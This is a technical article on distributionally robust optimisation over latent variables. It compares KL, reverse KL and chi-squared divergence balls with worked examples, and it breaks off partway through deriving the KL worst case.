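# Robust optimisation over latent distributions with KL, reverse KL and chi-squared constraints

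## The robust objective and its parts

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of choosing or testing a model when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss under one distribution, while the robust version minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a set, usually all distributions close to a best guess. Operations researchers and economists developed the method for problems such as uncertain demand and asset returns, but the same mathematics applies to latent variables in a machine-learning model. These are internal or unobserved quantities on which the loss depends, such as the random input of an image generator or the activations of a hidden layer.

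Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $z$ for the latent variable, $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the loss and $P$ for the distribution of $z$. Ordinary training solves

$$\min_\theta \; E_P[\ell(\theta,z)],$$

where $E_P$ is the average over values of $z$ from $P$. The answer is only as good as $P$. Namkoong (2020), in *Lecture 4*, gives the example of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark: the average error of the best models of the time worsened by 11 to 14% on a freshly collected test set. There is also a subtler problem, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list under several names, among them "the optimizer's curse" and plain overfitting. If $P$ is an estimate, minimising against it tends to favour whichever parameters profit most from the errors in the estimate.

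One old remedy throws the probabilities away. Pick a set of plausible values of $z$ and minimise the loss at the worst of them. This is robust optimisation, and its weakness is that a wildly improbable value counts exactly as much as a common one, so the answers can be very cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but lets them vary within limits:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho} \; E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

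$P$ is the base distribution, $D$ measures how far one distribution diverges from another, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest divergence allowed. The distributions $Q$ within that radius form a ball around $P$. When $\rho=0$, the ball contains only $P$ and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

The formula is usually read as a game. One player picks $\theta$, then an adversary sees $\theta$ and picks the $Q$ that maximises the expected loss. The adversary need not be a real opponent. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, speak of a "malevolent agent", but in their theory the agent is helpful because it exposes how a decision is fragile and so bounds how badly the decision can do.

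That bound is the main attraction. Let $R(\theta)$ be the value of the inner maximum. If the latent variable in real use follows some distribution $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ lies in the ball, then

$$E_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta,z)] \le R(\theta),$$

simply because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member of it. Nothing about the model's architecture enters. But the "if" carries a lot of weight, since outside the ball the inequality promises nothing at all. The bound is also on an average, so single values of $z$ can do much worse than $R(\theta)$. And it holds for the true maximum, which a computer may not find. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledge that their adversary, which works by gradient steps through a neural network, generally reaches an approximate stationary point and not a certified global maximum. A search that stops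 short gives a number below $R(\theta)$, and the real loss may exceed that number even when $Q^*$ is inside the ball.

The inner maximum can be used without the outer minimum to test a finished model, by holding $\theta$ fixed and finding the worst $Q$. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the maximisation as a way to construct a bad but plausible distribution, from which a tester can draw samples.

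### What the latent variable can be

Many generative models turn a vector $z$ of Gaussian noise into an output $G(z)$, such as an image or a pedestrian's path. Here $P$ is the noise distribution, the adversary makes unfavourable noise vectors more common, and the loss measures downstream error. The divergences defined below never increase when both distributions pass through the same function, so any noise distribution within $\rho$ of $P$ produces outputs whose distribution is within $\rho$ of the generator's usual one.

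Recent work often keeps the noise distribution fixed and lets the adversary change the generator. The method of Zhang, Li and Jin restricts the adversary to distributions that a chosen family of generators can produce. It measures distance by a Sinkhorn divergence, which is a smoothed version of how far mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a navigation task built on the trajectory generator SocialGAN, the robust decisions led to 50% fewer collisions than decisions made by assuming the generator was accurate. This result is encouraging for worst-case training on generated outcomes, but it is weak evidence about the balls treated here because the method used a different constraint.

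Now let $z$ be a network's activation, the vector of hidden-layer values that one example produces. An ordinary network computes this vector deterministically, so its distribution is concentrated on a single point, and reweighting a single point changes nothing. The modeller therefore has to choose a $P$ that has some spread. A natural choice is a Gaussian centred on the activation, with a covariance computed from the activations of many examples. The choice of covariance is a substantive assumption about which changes in the activation are plausible, and the network does not determine that choice.

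When noise is added to an input, the latent distribution is spread out from the start. The model receives $x+z$, where $x$ is the data point and $z$ is, for instance, Gaussian noise with mean zero, and an adversary tilts the noise distribution in whatever direction raises the loss. Diffusion models, which generate data by learning to undo noise, use a similar construction. Each step of their forward process shrinks the data slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise.

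The generator's noise has one distribution for the whole population of outputs, while the activation and the noisy input each have a distribution centred on a particular example. A variational autoencoder, a model that encodes data into latent vectors and decodes them again, has both kinds of distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) describes a prior over latent vectors that does not depend on the input, and an encoder that gives each input $x$ its own Gaussian, with a mean and variances that a network computes from $x$. A ball around the prior lets the adversary change which sorts of latent vector turn up overall, while a ball around the encoder's Gaussian lets it disturb the code of one given input.

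For base distributions $P_x$ centred on each example the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; E_x\Big[\max_{Q_x:\,D(Q_x\|P_x)\le\rho} E_{Q_x}[\ell(\theta,x,z)]\Big],$$

with a separate worst case, and a separate budget of $\rho$, for every $x$. Limiting only the average divergence over examples is a much looser rule. An adversary with an average budget of $\rho$ could leave 99% of the examples untouched and spend $100\rho$ on each of the rest. Zhang and Li's paper with Jin raises the same point about decisions: a guarantee averaged over training contexts need not say anything about the context in which somebody is deciding now.

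Population-wide balls are more common, and their $z$ is often just data. For example, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) places a ball around the empirical distribution of $n$ samples of preference data, which is used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The adversary can change how much each sample counts but cannot add new ones.

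### Likelihood ratios and the three balls

To say how far $Q$ is from $P$ one compares the probabilities they give to each outcome. The likelihood ratio is

$$L(z)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(z),$$

which for distributions with densities $q$ and $p$ is just $q(z)/p(z)$. Where $L=2$ the adversary has doubled the probability, and where $L=0.5$ it has halved it. $L$ is never negative, and its average under $P$ is 1, since the total probability must stay at 1. The useful identity is

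$$E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)] = E_P[L(z)\,\ell(\theta,z)].$$

In words, an average under the adversary's distribution is a weighted average under the base distribution, with $L$ as the weights.

This assumes that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. The restriction is severe when the base distribution $P$ is supported on $n$ data points, as the preference example shows, but mild when $P$ is Gaussian, because a Gaussian's density is positive everywhere and so any $Q$ with a density qualifies.

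An f-divergence is an average, under $P$, of a convex function $f$ of the likelihood ratio, where $f(1)=0$:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=E_P[f(L)].$$

Because $f$ is convex and $L$ has mean 1 under $P$, Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) gives $E_P[f(L)]\ge f(1)=0$. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero when $Q=P$. The choice of $f$ determines how heavily the divergence penalises the adversary for raising or lowering probabilities, and three choices give the KL, reverse KL and chi-squared balls compared here.

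| Ball | $f(L)$ | Constraint on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL (Kullback–Leibler) | $L\ln L$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\parallel P)=E_P[L\ln L]=E_Q[\ln L]\le\rho$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\ln L$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P\parallel Q)=E_P[-\ln L]\le\rho$ |
| Chi-squared | $(L-1)^2$ | $\chi^2(Q\parallel P)=E_P[(L-1)^2]\le\rho$ |

Some authors add a multiple of $L-1$ to $f$, which doesn't change the divergence because $L-1$ has mean zero. The two KL radii are in nats when the logarithms are natural.

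The literature names these divergences inconsistently. Here, "KL" means $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and "reverse KL" means $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, where $Q$ is the adversary's distribution and $P$ is the base distribution. Each divergence is an expectation under the distribution written first. Kuhn and colleagues call the reverse KL ball the likelihood ball, and Wen and Yang call its divergence "inclusive" KL. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) uses "Burg entropy" for the same divergence. It also lists $E_P[(L-1)^2]$, usually known as the Pearson form, as the "modified" χ²-distance and uses "χ²-distance" for a different quantity.

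A finite KL or chi-squared divergence requires $Q$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. A finite reverse KL divergence instead requires $P$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, so the reverse KL ball in its general form allows $Q$ to place some probability where $P$ has none.

A small case makes the formulas concrete. Suppose a generator's output fails on 10% of noise vectors, with loss 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the average loss under $P$ is 0.1. An adversary who raises the failure probability to $q$ uses $L=q/0.1$ on the failures and $L=(1-q)/0.9$ on everything else. The KL divergence is then

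$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$ the adversary can push $q$ up to the robust value of about 0.257. If the true failure rate in use is 20%, the divergence is about 0.044, which is inside the ball, so the bound holds. If it is 30%, the divergence is about 0.154 and the bound does not apply. The failure rate that a radius allows depends on the divergence, and the same $\rho=0.1$ allows up to about 0.282 in the reverse KL ball and about 0.195 in the chi-squared ball.

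### Gaussians and Mahalanobis length

Most of the latent distributions above are Gaussian. A multivariate Gaussian (or normal) distribution in $d$ dimensions has a mean vector $\mu$, which locates its centre, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The density at $z$ is proportional to

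$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\big).$$

The expression in the exponent supplies a natural unit of distance. For a shift $\delta$ of the mean, the Mahalanobis length is

$$m=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

In one dimension this is the shift divided by the standard deviation. In more dimensions it also takes account of correlation. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

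$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shifts $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same ordinary length, about 1.41. The first moves both activations up together, as they tend to move, so its Mahalanobis length is about 1.05. The second moves them in opposite directions, which they rarely do, so its Mahalanobis length is about 3.16. A limit on $m$ therefore confines the shift to an ellipse stretched along the directions in which the latent variable varies a lot. For a Gaussian whose covariance stays fixed, all three balls are limits on $m$.

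### Adversarial examples

A neighbouring line of work has a similar min-max form but no distribution for the adversary to choose. An adversarial example is an existing data point with a perturbation designed to make the model answer wrongly, typically one too small for a person to notice. Norm-ball adversarial training prepares the model for them by solving

$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

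where $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ caps the length of the perturbation $\delta$ in some norm. The same training can be applied to an activation in place of the input. The adversary here moves each point by a definite amount, whereas an f-divergence adversary reweights outcomes that were possible already. For attacks on an image's pixels Namkoong recommends a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far probability mass may travel and so does allow new points.

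### Where the method came from

Kuhn and colleagues report that distributionally robust optimisation is commonly credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's adversary could choose any distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so such sets always include some that ample data would rule out.

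Control engineers were meanwhile designing systems to keep working when their parameters drifted, and Hansen and Sargent brought the idea into economics. Their 2004 paper considers all models within a given relative entropy, or KL divergence, of a single "approximating model". The models are in continuous time, where an adversary limited to a finite KL divergence can change the drift of a random process but not its volatility. This is similar to letting an adversary change a Gaussian's mean but not its covariance. For a single Gaussian vector, however, a finite KL divergence also allows some changes of covariance, so forbidding them is an added restriction.

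Ben-Tal and colleagues brought f-divergence balls into robust optimisation in general form. They worked with a finite list of scenarios whose probabilities come from historical frequencies. They showed that the balls arise naturally as statistical confidence sets, and that a robust linear problem remains tractable for most of the usual choices of $f$. Hu and Hong then removed the restriction to a finite list for KL balls in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a report of January 2012. By treating the likelihood ratio as the unknown, they solved the adversary's problem for continuous and unbounded distributions and reduced the two-player game to a single minimisation. For a linear loss and a multivariate normal base distribution, they showed that the worst distribution in the whole KL ball is also normal, with the same covariance and a shifted mean.

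## Choosing between KL, reverse KL and chi-squared

For a small radius and a common failure, the choice of divergence hardly matters. Write the likelihood ratio as $L=1+t$, where $t$ is small and averages zero under $P$. Then $L\ln L\approx t+\tfrac12t^2$ and $-\ln L\approx -t+\tfrac12t^2$, while $(L-1)^2$ is exactly $t^2$. The linear terms average to zero, so the KL and reverse KL divergences are both about half the chi-squared divergence, and a fair comparison gives the chi-squared ball twice the radius. The confidence radius in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) scales in the same way, since it is proportional to $f''(1)$, which is 1 for KL and reverse KL and 2 for chi-squared.

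For the generator that fails on 10% of noise vectors, radii of 0.005 for KL and reverse KL and 0.01 for chi-squared let the adversary raise the failure rate to 13.1%, 13.3% and 13.0% respectively. But if the failure has a base probability of one in a million, the same radii allow about 0.09%, 0.5% and 0.01%, a fiftyfold spread. The expansion assumed that $L$ stays near 1, but an adversary targeting a rare failure makes $L$ very large on the noise vectors that cause it. The three balls differ mostly in how heavily their divergences penalise very large and very small values of $L$.

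### Where the adversary may put probability

Suppose the adversary puts probability $s$ on a region to which $P$ gives only $h$. The region contributes $h f(s/h)$ to the divergence. As $h$ shrinks to zero, this is $s\ln(s/h)$ for KL and roughly $s^2/h$ for chi-squared, and both go to infinity. The KL and chi-squared balls therefore exclude any distribution that puts mass where $P$ has none. For reverse KL the contribution is $-h\ln(s/h)$, which goes to zero, so new mass there adds nothing to the divergence, which comes only from the mass removed elsewhere.

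Removing all probability from a region, by setting $L=0$ there, adds a finite amount to the KL and chi-squared divergences, because $f(0)$ is 0 and 1 respectively, but it makes reverse KL infinite, because $-\ln 0$ is infinite. Every distribution in a reverse KL ball must therefore give positive probability wherever $P$ does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) gives Bayraksan and Love's terms: an adversary can "suppress" a scenario by giving it probability zero, or "pop" one by raising its probability from zero. KL only allows suppressing. By the same test, so does chi-squared, while reverse KL only allows popping.

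To delete a region of base probability $p$ and scale up the rest evenly, the adversary sets $L=1/(1-p)$ on what remains. This gives a KL divergence of $-\ln(1-p)$ and a chi-squared divergence of $p/(1-p)$. The adversary can therefore delete up to 39% of $P$ within a KL radius of 0.5, and up to half of it within a chi-squared radius of 1.

For reverse KL the natural move is a mixture:

$$Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\cdot(\text{anything}).$$

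Here $L$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ wherever $P$ has mass, so the divergence is at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. A radius of 0.5 therefore lets the adversary move $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, of the probability, all of it to a single point if that point is the worst one. The remaining 61% stays spread out like $P$. The adversary can instead remove almost all, but not all, of a region's probability. At radius 0.5, a region with 10% of the base probability can fall to about 0.03%.

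When $P$ is a list of data points or uniform noise on a cube, the ban on placing mass on sets with probability zero under $P$ confines the alternative distributions to those points or that cube. When $P$ is Gaussian, the ban excludes only unusual distributions, such as a point mass on a single vector, and the divergences differ mainly in how heavily they penalise departures from $P$.

Definitions of the chi-squared and reverse KL balls vary in the literature. We use the Pearson chi-squared ball, which Kuhn and colleagues distinguish from the Neyman ball. The Neyman ball swaps $P$ and $Q$ and so allows new mass, as reverse KL does. They also distinguish the general reverse KL ball from a "restricted" version, common since Ben-Tal and colleagues, that explicitly forbids new mass. Around a Gaussian, this restriction changes little because the adversary can concentrate the free 39% on a tiny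 region instead of a point.

### How far a rare failure can rise

Let a failure have probability $p$ under $P$. To raise it to $q$ as cheaply as possible, the adversary should multiply all failures by the same factor $q/p$ and everything else by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, since any unevenness inside either group adds to the average of a convex function without moving $q$. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove that the optimal likelihood ratio has this two-valued form for a broad class of divergences. The largest reachable $q$ then solves

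$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)=\rho.$$

Putting in the three functions gives

$$\text{KL:}\quad q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho,$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\rho,$$

$$\text{chi-squared:}\quad \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\rho.$$

Only the last has a solution in closed form, $q=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, with a cap at 1. The other two need a few steps of numerical root-finding. With radii that agree to second order, the results are:

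| Base probability of failure | KL, radius 0.5 | Reverse KL, radius 0.5 | Chi-squared, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 57% | 40% |
| 1% | 22% | 42% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 40% | 3.3% |
| One in a million | 5% | 39% | 0.1% |

The order in the top row is the reverse of the order in the other rows. When failure is already common, the adversary gains most by deleting the safe half of the distribution. A chi-squared radius of 1 is just large enough to allow this, whereas reverse KL rules it out at any radius. When failure is rare, the adversary has to multiply a small probability by a large factor, which chi-squared limits most and reverse KL least.

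As $p$ goes to zero, the chi-squared column approaches $q\approx\sqrt{\rho p}$, so a failure a hundred times rarer has a worst case ten times smaller. For KL, the term $q\ln(q/p)$ dominates and $q\approx\rho/\ln(1/p)$, which falls extremely slowly. This approximation also converges slowly. At $p=10^{-6}$ it gives 3.6%, while the exact answer is 5.1%. For reverse KL, the first term vanishes, leaving $-\ln(1-q)=\rho$, so $q$ tends to $1-e^{-\rho}$ rather than to zero. Birghila and colleagues derive limits of this kind for general $f$. The worst case tends to zero if $f(L)/L$ grows without bound for large $L$, and to a positive value if it doesn't. Their printed equation for the second case has a minus sign that should be a plus, as one of their worked examples confirms.

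Which column is reasonable depends on why $p$ is small. Sometimes a one-in-a-million figure rests on solid evidence, and a worst case of one in a thousand already allows for a large error. More often with latent variables, the figure comes from the far tail of a Gaussian chosen for convenience, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten thousand. KL allows for an error of that size and still gives a one-in-a-million failure a lower worst-case probability than a 1% failure.

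Reverse KL barely makes that distinction. Its 39% is a property of the radius and says nothing about the failure. For any loss with a maximum, the mixture above gives

$$\max_Q E_Q[\ell]\;\ge\; e^{-\rho}\,E_P[\ell]+(1-e^{-\rho})\max_z \ell(z),$$

so a large part of the objective is the old robust optimisation that ignores probabilities. On a generator with Gaussian noise, somebody minimising it would spend much of the effort on the single worst noise vector in the whole space, however implausible that vector is.

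### Losses without a ceiling

So far a failure has had a loss of 1, but the same calculation applies when losses can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a non-negative loss exceeds $x$ with probability $p_x$ under $P$. If the adversary can raise this probability to $q$, the worst-case expected loss is at least $xq$, so it can be finite only if $xq$ stays bounded as $x$ grows.

Under chi-squared, $q\approx\sqrt{\rho p_x}$, so $xq$ stays bounded only if $p_x$ falls at least about as fast as $1/x^2$. Under KL, $q\approx\rho/\ln(1/p_x)$, so $p_x$ must fall exponentially. Under reverse KL, $q$ never drops below $1-e^{-\rho}$, so $xq$ grows without bound however fast $p_x$ falls.

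The exact conditions follow the same pattern. A KL worst case is finite when the loss has a finite exponential moment, meaning that $E_P[e^{s\ell}]$ is finite for some $s>0$. A chi-squared worst case is finite when the loss has finite variance. A reverse KL worst case needs a loss with an upper limit. The last condition is visible in the formula that *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives for the reverse KL worst case, where one of the variables must be at least as large as the maximum loss over all possible outcomes. For a standard Gaussian $z$ in one dimension the conditions sort losses like this:

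| Loss | KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything between 0 and 1 | finite | finite | finite |
| $z^2$ | finite | infinite | finite |
| $e^{z}$ | infinite | infinite | finite |
| $e^{z^2/3}$ | infinite | infinite | infinite |

All four losses have a finite average under $P$. Most losses on neural networks fall in the top two rows. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, grows at most linearly in $z$ when the network consists of linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero), and squared error grows at most quadratically. For these losses, the worst case is finite under KL and chi-squared but infinite over the full reverse KL ball. A modeller can cap the loss, but then the answer depends heavily on the cap, because the adversary puts up to 39% of the mass where the loss reaches it. The modeller can instead restrict $Q$ to Gaussians with the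 same covariance as $P$, which makes the worst case finite but removes most of the adversary's freedom.

Choosing between KL and chi-squared is awkward in finance and insurance, where heavy tails are common. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) examine which tails each ball contains. If the loss is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian, then every KL ball around it, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. This is because the adversary can take any infinite-mean distribution at a finite divergence from the lognormal and mix in a tiny share of it. The mixture still has an infinite mean, but its divergence from the lognormal is close to zero.

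Chi-squared errs in the other direction, since Kruse and colleagues show that it admits only tails of the same type as the base distribution. Around a lognormal it contains lognormals with a somewhat larger variance parameter but no power laws (tails that fall like a power of $x$). Around a Gaussian it allows wider Gaussian tails, but only with less than twice the variance. Using it for such a loss assumes that the model has the right type of tail, which limited data can rarely establish. KL is much broader around a Gaussian, where its ball includes power laws with finite variance.

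Polynomial divergences such as chi-squared suit power-law losses well. Birghila and colleagues show that the chi-squared worst case halves the tail index, which is roughly the number of finite moments. The 2,167 large Danish fire-insurance claims they study have a fitted tail index of 2.03, so the worst-case index would be 1.015 and the mean would barely be finite. They instead used a similar divergence with $L$ raised to the power 2.86 rather than 2, and a radius of 0.01 estimated from the data. The resulting worst-case tail was only slightly more pessimistic than ordinary 95% confidence intervals.

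For the losses in between, Kruse and colleagues design a divergence to suit the base distribution. The modeller picks a power $\theta$ such that distributions with a finite $\theta$-th moment seem plausible and heavier-tailed ones do not. The function $f$ is $L\ln L$ up to some threshold, and beyond it grows at a rate matched to the base distribution's tail, so that the ball admits the plausible tails and excludes the rest. For one lognormal, $f$ grows like $L\,e^{\theta\sqrt{\ln L}}$, which is faster than KL but slower than any power of $L$ above the first. Their example is the severity of solar particle events, which matters for the safety of spacecraft crews and which physicists often model with a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution. The worst case in this example is infinite under KL but finite under the new divergence. However, the modeller must choose $\theta$ as well as the radius, and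 different pairs can give the same worst-case mean. For Gaussian latent variables with ordinary network losses, the new divergence seems unnecessary.

### The case for KL and the case for chi-squared

Most of this literature uses KL by default, and it is a good default for Gaussian latent variables. It amplifies rare failures strongly while still accounting for how rare they are, and it works for any loss with a finite exponential moment. It is also convenient, because the single minimisation that Hu and Hong derived is convex when the original loss is convex in the parameters. A neural network's loss is not, but the adversary's half of the problem still simplifies. Kruse and colleagues criticise KL in general but recommend it without reservation for losses with exponential or lighter tails.

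The best argument for chi-squared is that its radius has a plain meaning. Kuhn and colleagues give the identity

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=\sup_g\frac{(E_Q[g]-E_P[g])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(g)},$$

where $g$ ranges over all bounded functions of $z$. A radius of 1 therefore says that no such quantity may have its mean moved by more than one standard deviation, where the standard deviation is the one under $P$. The chi-squared column of the first table is this rule applied to a failure indicator. With $g$ equal to the loss, the rule caps the increase in expected loss at $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$, which is why minimising over a chi-squared ball is close to adding a penalty on the loss's standard deviation. An engineer who knows how much such averages vary between deployments can reason about that directly. Nobody has comparable intuitions about 0.5 nats.

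The weakness of chi-squared shows in the bottom row of the table, where it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to no more than one in a thousand. That may be too low for a test meant to find catastrophes this rare. Raising the radius to compensate makes the ball far too large for common failures. To let a one-in-a-million failure reach 5%, as KL does at radius 0.5, the chi-squared radius would have to be about 2,500, which would also let any failure with a base probability above 0.04% happen every time.

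### Reverse KL and sampled data

The considerations above don't favour reverse KL, but it is most useful when $P$ is the empirical distribution of $N$ independent samples and the concern is that the sample is unrepresentative.

Suppose that there are finitely many possible outcomes. The likelihood of a candidate $Q$ is the probability it gives to the observed data, and the empirical distribution $P$ has the highest likelihood of all. Taking logarithms and grouping equal samples gives

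$$\frac1N\ln\frac{\text{likelihood of }Q}{\text{likelihood of }P}=-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

So the reverse KL ball of radius $\rho$ is the set of distributions that make the data at least $e^{-N\rho}$ times as likely as the best fit does, hence the name "likelihood ball". With 100 samples and a radius of 0.02, this minimum is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Kuhn and colleagues add that the ball contains the distributions that pass a G-test, a standard test of whether a distribution fits the data.

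Reverse KL also allows for outcomes missing from the sample. An outcome with a true probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time. KL and chi-squared balls around such a sample exclude the outcome at every radius, so they also exclude the true distribution. Reverse KL allows the outcome a probability of up to $1-e^{-\rho}$, so a radius $\rho$ of just over 0.01 is enough to allow the true 1%.

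Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turn this into an optimality theorem for the reverse KL ball, which they call simply "KL". For a finite set of outcomes, they show that the chance of any decision's true average loss exceeding its worst case over the ball shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho N}$, apart from factors that grow more slowly. Every other closed, convex set of distributions that gives the same guarantee for all losses must contain the reverse KL ball. A KL ball would need an infinite radius to give the same guarantee.

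Reverse KL also does well under other assumptions, but it is not the only divergence that does. Kuhn and colleagues report a theorem by Lam that, at a fixed confidence level and with a radius that shrinks like $1/N$, reverse KL gives the least conservative upper bound on the expected loss as the sample grows. But they also report that Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong found similar guarantees for a broader class of f-divergences. Reverse KL is special mainly when the chance of error needs to fall exponentially.

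These theorems all concern sampling error and assume that future outcomes come from the same distribution as the data, so they do not apply if that distribution changes after the data are collected. They also do not apply to a Gaussian that a modeller chose as a generator's noise distribution, because no sample was involved, so they give no reason to prefer reverse KL in that case.

### What a ball around data leaves out

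A more basic objection applies when outcomes are continuous. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out that a "Kullback-Leibler" ball around an empirical distribution contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero, because every member of the ball must put positive probability on each sampled point, which a distribution with a density never does. As worded, this reason applies to reverse KL. KL and chi-squared balls also exclude the true distribution, but because their members can put probability only on the sampled points. With all three divergences, the worst case over the ball therefore guarantees nothing about the true distribution.

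Under a KL or chi-squared constraint, the adversary cannot add new samples, so the worst case never exceeds the largest loss in the sample. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this cap can guarantee an exponentially shrinking probability of error, because a sufficiently rare extreme loss will be absent from the sample too often.

Reverse KL avoids the cap because its free mass can go to unsampled points, but it can still fail. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which outcomes are uniform between −1 and 1, the decision is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is continuous in both. For every radius below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) and any sample size, the decision that minimises the worst-case loss has, with probability 1, a true average loss above that worst case. Roughly, the loss oscillates so quickly as the decision changes that some decision always has a low loss at every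 sampled point. This is overfitting, and a very flexible model could plausibly do something similar.

Their remedy is to smooth the divergence. The adversary first moves the sampled points slightly, to any distribution $P'$ within a small Wasserstein distance $\tau$ of $P$, and then picks $Q$ from the reverse KL ball around $P'$:

$$D_\tau(P,Q)=\min_{P':\,W(P,P')\le\tau}\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q)\le\rho.$$

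For any $\tau>0$, the exponential guarantee holds again for every continuous loss on a bounded set of outcomes. As $\tau$ shrinks, the smoothed ball approaches the ordinary reverse KL ball, so the method loses very little of the optimality when $\tau$ is small.

However, the guarantee can require a large sample before it becomes informative. For a variant based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, a close relative of Wasserstein distance, Liu and colleagues bound the chance of error by $(8/\tau)^{C}e^{-\rho N}$, where $C$ is the number of balls of radius $\tau/2$ needed to cover the outcomes. On the interval from −1 to 1 with $\tau=0.1$, $C$ is 20, and with $\rho=0.1$ the bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until $N$ passes 876. $C$ grows exponentially with the dimension, so the bound is of no practical use for latent vectors with hundreds of coordinates. Liu and colleagues also warn that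 for complicated losses the answer may become very sensitive to $\tau$.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn would replace the divergence here with a Wasserstein ball, which contains continuous distributions and can be a confidence set. This approach also scales poorly with dimension. Liu and colleagues note that the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks no faster than about $N^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so in 100 dimensions a tenfold smaller radius takes $10^{100}$ times as much data. In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) use divergence balls to model errors in the likelihoods of outcomes and Wasserstein balls to model errors in the outcomes themselves, and their framework lets the adversary introduce both.

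With a Gaussian base distribution, the support problem returns only in a milder form, when a finite set of samples represents the Gaussian. Reweighting the samples then cannot put any weight on a failure that none of them hits.

| Ball | Suits | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Gaussian latent variables with ordinary network losses; rare failures whose base probabilities are only roughly right | the loss has heavier than exponential tails; $P$ is a small sample that may miss important outcomes |
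| Chi-squared | losses with heavy tails but finite variance; limits stated as shifts in standard deviations | the main concern is very rare failures; the type of tail is itself in doubt |
| Reverse KL | sampling error with a finite set of outcomes; bounded losses where unseen outcomes matter | the loss has no maximum; rare and common failures should count differently |
| Smoothed reverse KL | sampling error with continuous, bounded outcomes in a few dimensions | the latent space has many dimensions |
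| Tail-tailored divergence | lognormal or Weibull losses, where KL gives infinity and chi-squared admits too few tails | the loss is bounded or has light tails, so that KL already works |

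## Computing the worst case by reweighting samples

For all three balls, finding the worst distribution in an infinite set reduces to finding one or two numbers. Given those numbers, the likelihood ratio at each latent vector depends only on the loss there, so a modeller can draw samples from $P$, compute their losses and convert the losses into weights.

For example, suppose four noise vectors have losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and $P$ gives each a probability of 25%. The mean loss is 2 and the variance is 3.5. The calculations below use a radius of 0.5 for KL and reverse KL and 1 for chi-squared, so the three constraints match to second order.

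### The KL worst case

Hold $\theta$ fixed and write $\ell$ for the loss at $z$. Since an average under $Q$ is a weighted average under $P$, the adversary's problem is

$$\max_{L\ge0}\;E_P[L\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[L]=1,\quad E_P[L\ln L]\le\rho.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each constraint with a price. Let $\lambda\ge0$ be the price of a nat of divergence and $\eta$ the price of a unit of probability. The adversary now chooses $L$ freely to maximise

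$$E_P[L\ell-\lambda L\ln L-\eta L]+\lambda\rho+\eta.$$

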